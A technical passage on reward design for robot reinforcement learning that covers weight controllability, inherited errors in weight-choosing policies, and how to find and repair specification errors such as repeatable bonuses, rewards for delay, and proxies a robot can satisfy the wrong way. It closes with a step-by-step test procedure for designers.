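A weight is useful as a control only if raising it reliably improves performance on its objective. Mousa and colleagues measure this controllability with Spearman's rank correlation. For each objective, they rank the tested settings by weight and by the return the robot earned, compare the two rankings, and average the results over the objectives. A score of 1 means the rankings match exactly for every objective.

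Suppose an operator tries speed weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the robot's returns for speed are 3, 9 and 6. The correlation between weight and return is 0.5, because the middle weight gives the highest return. If the returns were 3, 6 and 9, the correlation would be 1. Both cases have the same three returns for speed, so a measure of the range of available trade-offs would be the same for both.

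Over 100 weightings in simulation, the score was 0.93 for efficiency, 0.83 for stability and 0.77 for tracking, or 0.84 on average. It fell when Mousa and colleagues handled the gait terms differently. In the following comparison, hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores the policy's trade-offs dominate:

| Gait terms | Controllability | Falls | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
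| fixed, outside the operator's control | 0.74 | 6.0% | 0.69 |
| removed | 0.64 | 13.1% | 0.91 |
| merged into the three objectives | 0.70 | 16.5% | 0.63 |
| added as a fourth objective | 0.45 | 21.8% | 0.51 |

Removing the gait terms gave the widest range of trade-offs but made the effect of the weights less predictable and more than doubled the falls. At its strongest setting, a training term that rewards the policy for acting differently under different weights raised the hypervolume from 0.56 to 0.85 but cut controllability from 0.80 to 0.48. The robot's behaviour varied more but matched the weights less closely. In both cases, a designer who selected policies by hypervolume alone would have picked the wrong one.

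The measure ignores the size of an effect, so returns of 6.00, 6.01 and 6.02 in the right order still score 1. With three or more objectives, even an ideal policy can score below 1, because the return on one objective also depends on how the remaining weight is divided among the others. Small differences in the score may mean little, since the standard design scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.74 in three separate evaluations.

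Even when changing the weights reliably changes the returns, the robot's behaviour may not match the name of the objective. The tracking reward scores how closely the robot follows its commanded velocity, but on the real robot the tracking setting had a larger velocity error than equal weights at all three speeds tested, although its position error was smaller. The velocity error may have been larger because the reward flattens out for large errors, while the error measure penalises those most heavily.

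Namura and colleagues found that payload weights below 0.4 failed more obviously. The robot scored worse on movement as well as on the payload. It often dropped its boxes, which ended the test run. During training, it could keep walking after dropping them and still earn points for movement, so the low weights had taught it a behavior that the task itself didn't allow.

For a task with phases, a designer would also need to test the transitions, because a policy that responds correctly to each fixed set of weights may still stumble or push too hard when the weights change mid-movement.

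### Errors that the weight chooser inherits

When a second policy sets the weights, the designer still has to decide how much each objective matters, but does so in the second policy's reward. Namura and colleagues' weight adjuster varies the weights it sends to the walking policy, but it learns from a reward whose own weights are fixed, including 1.5 for following the commanded speed and 2 for keeping each box centred.

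If that exchange rate is wrong, the adjuster will learn to choose the wrong weights. Suppose a weight-conditioned arm can pass the clamp from the earlier example at any of the four speeds, and the second policy that sets its weights loses 1 point per second and 10 per collision. That policy will always choose the weights that produce the fastest, riskiest movement, even though the arm can move more carefully, because the time saved outweighs the added collision penalty.

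Alegre and colleagues showed that the weights a high-level policy chooses depend strongly on its reward. They trained one policy rewarded by a discriminator that scored 30 frames of movement at a time and another rewarded by one that scored only 2. For the same walking motion and the same lower-level policy, the 2-frame version put more weight on velocity, while the 30-frame version put more on the lower body and feet.

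A language model can repeat errors in the evidence it receives. Wang and colleagues' method gives the model the written conditions that the robot failed to meet. If nobody wrote a condition about keeping the end of a part free for insertion, that condition will never appear as unmet, and changing the weights can't add it. They reduce this risk with a separate test of task success, which they fix before the model writes its program, so the model can adjust the weights but not the definition of success. They reject any program that declares a task complete when the task fails this test.

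Restricting the allowed weights limits the damage a bad choice can do. For example, a designer could keep the collision weight at or above 0.3 during the approach, whatever value the second policy outputs. This minimum doesn't cap the number of collisions, and it helps only if the robot behaves acceptably at 0.3, which the designer can test before adding the second policy.

Comparing the chooser with fixed weights on actual success, rather than on the chooser's own reward, can reveal a problem but not its cause. The payload adjuster did worse than the best fixed weights, although it could have copied any fixed setting by keeping its weights constant. Its reward may have favoured the wrong balance, it may not have learned to maximise that reward, or its sensors may not have provided enough information about the terrain and the boxes. Checking whether the best fixed weights also earn more of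 the adjuster's reward, as in the test described earlier, would help to distinguish a failure to maximise the reward from a wrong reward.

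## Finding specification errors in phase-dependent rewards

Each phase that a designer adds to a reward brings new terms, bonuses and a boundary, any of which can make an unwanted behaviour earn more than the intended one. The designer can find many of these errors before training by calculating what different behaviours would earn, and others in logs that record each term separately for each phase.

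### Bonuses that a robot can collect repeatedly

Suppose a robot earns 5 points each time it grasps a part and 20 for placing it, and placing the part ends the episode. Doing the task properly, with one grasp and one placement, earns 25 points. If there is time for ten grasps, a robot that keeps picking up the part and dropping it earns 50, ignoring discounting. Placing the part after the tenth grasp raises the total to 70.

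The 70-point policy succeeds every time, so a designer who watches only the success rate will miss the error. A better indicator of the error is the number of grasps per placed part, which should be close to 1 but is 10 here. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example of a robot footballer that earns points for touching the ball as well as for scoring, and can earn more from touches than from goals.

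In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known errors in reward shaping to extra rewards that don't come from a potential. Their repair is the shaping formula introduced earlier, which pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, where Φ is a state's potential. Over three moves, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

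The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. A robot therefore can't gain anything by going in a loop.

In the example, the designer can set the potential to 5 while the robot holds the part and 0 otherwise, including after it has placed the part. Without discounting, a grasp earns 5 points and a drop loses 5, so grasping and dropping the part ten times earns nothing. Placing the part earns 20 − 5 = 15 points. Every episode that ends with a placed part therefore earns 20 points in total, however often the robot dropped it. The robot still gets 5 points as soon as it grasps the part, which helps it learn.

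The reward for holding the part and the handling of the time limit are both easy to get wrong. With a discount factor of 0.995, the robot loses 0.025 points at every step while it holds the part, because 0.995 × 5 − 5 = −0.025. This loss looks like a bug in the logs, but removing it would stop the rewards from the potential from cancelling out. If time runs out while the robot is holding the part and the code leaves the potential at 5, the robot keeps those 5 points. A robot that drops the part in more than three quarters of its placement attempts would then do better to hold it until the end.

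Ng and colleagues also show that any other kind of extra reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. A bonus for only the first grasp of each episode would be safe here, since the robot has to grasp the part anyway. But the policy and critic would need an input showing whether the robot has already collected the bonus.

Weights that change with the phase can stop shaping rewards from cancelling. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study shaping for rewards that have a separate component for each objective. Suppose a designer multiplies the grasping component by 1 during the approach and by 0.4 during transport. The robot earns 5 points for a grasp, which moves it into the transport phase, but loses only 2 for dropping the part during transport. It gains 3 points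 each time it grasps and drops the part, so doing this ten times earns more than placing the part. The designer can prevent this by multiplying the potential by the weight before taking the difference. Holding the part during transport then has a potential of 2, so the grasp reward and the drop penalty cancel again.

### Bonuses for staying in a phase

A robot can also collect a bonus repeatedly without leaving the phase. If holding a part gave 5 points per step, five steps of holding would give more points than placing it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes direct shaping, which gives a reward equal to Φ at every step, from the potential-based form, which rewards only increases in Φ.

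In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated Jaco arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, in episodes of 150 steps. One version of their reward gave the robot 0.125 points per step for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having lifted it and 1 once the bricks were stacked. While designing the reward, they found that a robot might not stack the bricks because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

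Suppose 100 steps remain, and letting go of the brick means 10 steps without reward. Holding on earns 25 points and a successful stack earns 90. If a failed attempt earns nothing, holding on earns more on average until the robot succeeds in at least 28% of its attempts. A robot that had already mastered stacking would stack the bricks, so getting stuck in the holding phase is partly a failure of exploration. In the logs, the holding phase would fill the rest of each episode and attempts to stack would disappear. The robots that got stuck in the sit phase of the back-flip would show the same pattern.

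Popov and colleagues made the reward easier to learn from by starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, so that the robot could practise stacking. This improved results with all three shaped rewards they tried. When they instead started episodes at points along a trained controller's successful attempts, the robot learned the whole task from the stacking reward alone. A designer who starts episodes this way can leave out the intermediate bonuses and so avoid any errors in them.

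### Rewards for taking longer

The reward in Tao and colleagues' cube-pushing experiment has three terms, each equal to 1 or −1 at every step. They reward the robot for disturbing no obstacle, for approaching or pushing the cube, and for not slowing down. A robot that does everything right receives 3 points per step. If the episode ends when the cube falls off the table, the robot stops receiving these points once it succeeds.

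The discount factor is 0.995 and a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a perfect attempt of n steps has a return of

3 + 3γ + … + 3γⁿ⁻¹ = 600 (1 − 0.995ⁿ)

A robot that stands still disturbs no obstacles, makes no progress and doesn't slow down, which earns 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 point per step. These are the returns for four behaviours:

| Behaviour | Points per step | Duration | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect success | 3 | 3.8 s | about 190 |
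| perfect success at half the speed | 3 | 7.6 s | about 320 |
| standing still | 1 | 60 s | about 200 |
| rocking back and forth | 1.67 | 60 s | about 330 |

Under the reward as printed, a slow success therefore earns more than a fast one, and any success in less than about 4.0 seconds earns less than doing nothing.

The rocking robot exploits a progress term that ignores the size of a movement. In each cycle, it takes one step away from the cube by turning two joints at once, then two steps towards it by turning one joint at a time, starting with the joint that moves the tool less. The tool slows down only once per cycle. Over the three steps, the robot earns 3 points from the obstacle term and 1 from each of the other two terms, although it ends up where it began.

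The policy that Tao and colleagues reported took only 3.8 seconds, so the robot didn't learn to delay. The code may differ from the printed formulas, or training may have stopped before the robot discovered that moving slowly increases the return. At least one formula does contain a misprint. As printed, the obstacle term gives −1 whenever the obstacles' speed is at least zero, which is always. This would reduce the return for standing still to about −200, but halving the speed of a perfect success would still raise its return from about 63 to about 107.

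The designer can check the logs for this error by plotting return against duration for successful episodes only. If longer episodes have higher returns, the reward favors delay.

One repair is a bonus for finishing, but it has to be large. With a bonus of B just after the last step, a perfect attempt has a return of

600 (1 − γⁿ) + Bγⁿ = 600 + (B − 600) γⁿ

This falls as n grows only if B is above 600, the amount a robot would earn by collecting 3 points per step forever. With a bonus of 100, the robot would still gain by waiting, even though 100 is much larger than terms of 1 and −1.

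Another repair is to let the episode continue after success and keep giving the highest reward, as Popov and colleagues did for stacked bricks. A robot that finishes sooner receives that reward for longer.

Subtracting 3 points from every step would also remove the reward for delay, but perfect attempts would then all score zero, so the designer would need a small time penalty to favour fast ones. If failures can also end the episode, however, the robot may learn to fail early, the risk that Freitag and colleagues avoided with their mobile robot. None of these changes makes the progress term depend on distance, but the designer can achieve that by rewarding the amount of progress, as potential-based shaping does.

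### A proxy that a robot can satisfy in the wrong way

A phase usually ends when some measurement passes a threshold, and the robot may find an unintended way to pass it. For example, in the same brick-stacking study, Popov and colleagues report that one of their robots flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explain in *Specification gaming* (2020) that the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face without lifting the brick.

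This happened in 2017, while the researchers were still designing the reward. Their finished policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated trials from random starting positions.

Suppose a reward counts a 4 cm tall brick as grasped when its bottom face is at least 3 cm above the table. The robot can pass this test by flipping the brick, which puts that face at 4 cm. Measuring from the centre would be safer, because the centre is at 2 cm whether the brick is upright or upside down. But if the brick were 7 cm long, the robot could stand it on end and raise the centre to 3.5 cm. The threshold therefore has to be higher than the measured point can get while the brick is resting on the table.

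In a reward with phases, this kind of error does more damage because the measurement often also triggers the next phase. After the flip, the robot would start earning rewards for carrying a brick that it isn't holding. The designer can check for this by logging a second measurement of the same event, such as the contact force at the fingers, and looking for episodes where the two conflict.

Adding conditions makes a proxy harder to satisfy by accident. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They note that designers can easily miss one of these conditions, and that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one did not. A reward that has worked so far can therefore fail after an algorithm upgrade.

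### Visual rewards that score the wrong object highly

A designer who can't measure a phase's goal directly may use a learned reward, a model that scores how well camera images match a written instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) shows how such a reward can teach a robot to perform the instructed action on the wrong object.

In their first simulated task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They started with a policy that sometimes opened the upper drawer instead and trained it further on scores from Robometer, a visual reward model. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's measurement of whether the middle drawer was open.

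| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| simulator's measurement | 31% | 16% |

The success rate rose with both rewards, so a designer who tracked only success would have trusted Robometer. Testing the model's overall accuracy would also have reassured the designer. When Luo and colleagues compared a random success with a random failure, Robometer gave the success the higher score 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure hid this problem because in most failures the robot made little progress and received a low score.

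Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard formula. If training maximises reward with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the best new policy produces an attempt τ with a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β)

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it competes with, which in the drawer task were all the other attempts. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer attempts can become more frequent without outscoring successes because both replace attempts that achieved little.

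In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so each wrong stack replaced a right one, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes. In one layout, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and right ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase in this layout, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. With the two cubes' positions swapped, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose to 88%, so a test in that layout alone would have missed the error.

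Their repair removes the points that a robot earns by moving objects the instruction doesn't mention. After each attempt, the simulator puts those objects back where they started and re-renders the images, which Robometer then scores. In the layout where wrong stacks had increased, the average score for wrong stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01. Training on this reward raised success from 19% to 82% and left no wrong stacks. In the drawer task, the results matched those of the simulator's own measurement. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back didn't help, which confirms that the reset made the difference.

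The drawer result also held on a real Franka arm. In 120 trials per reward, the arm opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time after training on Robometer and 10.8% after training on the re-rendered reward. Success rates were similar, at 17.5% with Robometer and 18.3% with the re-rendered reward.

A designer can predict the problem before training by running the starting policy, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and comparing the average score for each label. Luo and colleagues' predictions were correct in all nine studies, though they made two of the predictions after training. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

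The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and from hardware tests of only the drawer task. Re-rendering also needs access to the simulator's state, so it can't correct a reward during training on a real robot. It addresses only one kind of mistake. If the robot damages the right object while moving it, the new images will show the same damage as the old ones.

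### Progress scores that stay high after a mistake

Other learned rewards estimate the robot's progress through the task. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that this estimate makes sense during a successful attempt but becomes ambiguous when something goes wrong. If a robot drops a cup next to its target, the image may look much like one from late in a successful attempt. In their recordings of failed attempts on a real robot, progress scores often stayed high after a drop or a stall. In a phase-dependent reward, the designer would see a high score in a late phase even though the object had stopped moving.

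Their alternative scores the latest change instead of the current position. They train a model on successful demonstrations only. From recent images and the instruction, it predicts how a compressed description of the scene should change over the next half second. The reward then compares the actual change with the prediction:

reward = c × m − 0.3 (1 − m)

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. The size score m is the size of the smaller change divided by that of the larger. A movement in the right direction that is half or twice the expected size has a reward of 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If nothing moves, the reward is −0.3, and if the movement is the expected size but in the opposite direction, the reward is −1.

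Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots to close a drawer and a microwave, with five runs for each task and reward. The robots reached almost full success on both tasks with the researchers' new reward, but learned neither with Robo-Dopamine, a progress-based reward. For the microwave, the researchers also ranked the policies saved during training by how much reward each earned. Among the top fifth, average success was 100% with the new reward and 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine.

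On a real robot, they used the rewards to label recorded attempts at four tasks and improve an existing policy. The policy succeeded in 69 of 200 trials with their reward, 56 with Robometer, 45 with Robo-Dopamine and 34 without any reward. The gain over the original policy is clear, but the difference from Robometer could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.2).

The formula may have a loophole of its own. Suppose a robot makes five correct movements, which earn 5 points, and then undoes them in a single half second. The reversal is five times larger than expected, so m is 0.2 and the reward is −0.2 − 0.24 = −0.44. The robot would have lost 5 points by undoing the movements at normal speed. Gains and losses don't cancel as they do with potential-based shaping, so a robot could in principle gain reward by advancing slowly and reversing quickly. The robots in these tests evidently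 didn't learn to do this, but the designer of a longer task should look for it.

It is also unclear whether the new reward would pass Luo and colleagues' check for wrong objects. The new reward scored 0.95 at telling successful attempts from failed ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But Robometer scored 0.93 on the same recordings, and robots trained with it learned to open the wrong drawer.

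### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Designers usually find specification errors by training a robot, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. But the adjusted reward may suit only the algorithm and settings the designer used.

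Booth and colleagues tested this on a simple grid where an agent has to eat as often as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking with 0.8 (correlation 0.07). Most pairs of learning algorithms also produced unrelated rankings.

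The cube-pushing reward shows how a discount factor can have this effect. With a discount factor of 0.995, standing still earns slightly more than a perfect success in 3.8 seconds. At 0.95, standing still earns 20 points and the perfect success earns about 59, while taking twice as long to succeed adds only about one point. A designer who tuned the reward at 0.95 would not have noticed a problem.

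Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the grid. Twenty-two of them tried more than one reward and settled on one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Of these 22, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. More seriously, 53% of all participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts.

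The main cause was that participants judged how good each state was on its own and didn't consider how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and −0.05 for being both. With these rewards, an agent can earn 0.5 points at every step by standing at the water and drinking.

If the food is three steps away, an agent that isn't interrupted by thirst earns 1.5 points on the way there, about 10 while eating and −0.15 on the way back. That is about 0.71 points per step, so the trip is worthwhile. If the food is nine steps away, an uninterrupted trip earns only 0.50 points per step, and thirst interrupts 61% of trips, so the agent does better by staying at the water. Booth and colleagues confirmed that this reward worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

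The study covers only one small grid, where the true goal was easy to measure. But the arithmetic applies to any task with phases, because a phase's total reward depends on both its duration and the reward per step. If a designer tunes a reward with the part 10 cm from the hole, the policy that maximizes that reward may be different at 50 cm.

The results also give reason to doubt comparisons between algorithms, because a reward tuned for one may put the others at a disadvantage. In the back-flip experiment, for example, the baselines used reward weights derived from the winning algorithm's training.

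### A test procedure

A designer can check for all of these errors with a few tests, which take little time compared with training.

1. **Score simple policies by hand.** Before training, calculate the return for standing still, ending the episode as early as possible, repeating each bonus, and waiting at each phase boundary. Use the real discount factor and time limit. Compare the results with a fast success and a slow one, for the shortest and longest distances the robot will meet. If an unwanted policy earns more than the fast success, correct the reward first.

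2. **Log every term by phase.** For each episode, record the total for each term in each phase, the time spent in the phase and the number of times the robot entered it. An average over the whole episode can hide a grasp bonus that the robot collected ten times. For a learned reward, record the score just before and just after a drop.

3. **Judge success independently.** Use a measurement that plays no part in the reward, or ask a person to watch videos. Sort the failures by type as well as counting them, because harmful failures can increase while success is rising. Then look at the episodes with the highest returns. If many of them are failures, the reward is probably wrong.

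4. **Repeat the training with other settings.** Change the discount factor or the algorithm and see whether the robot still learns the task. If it doesn't, apply the test described earlier by scoring both policies under the new settings. If the successful policy from the first run earns less than the failed one, the reward worked only with the original settings.
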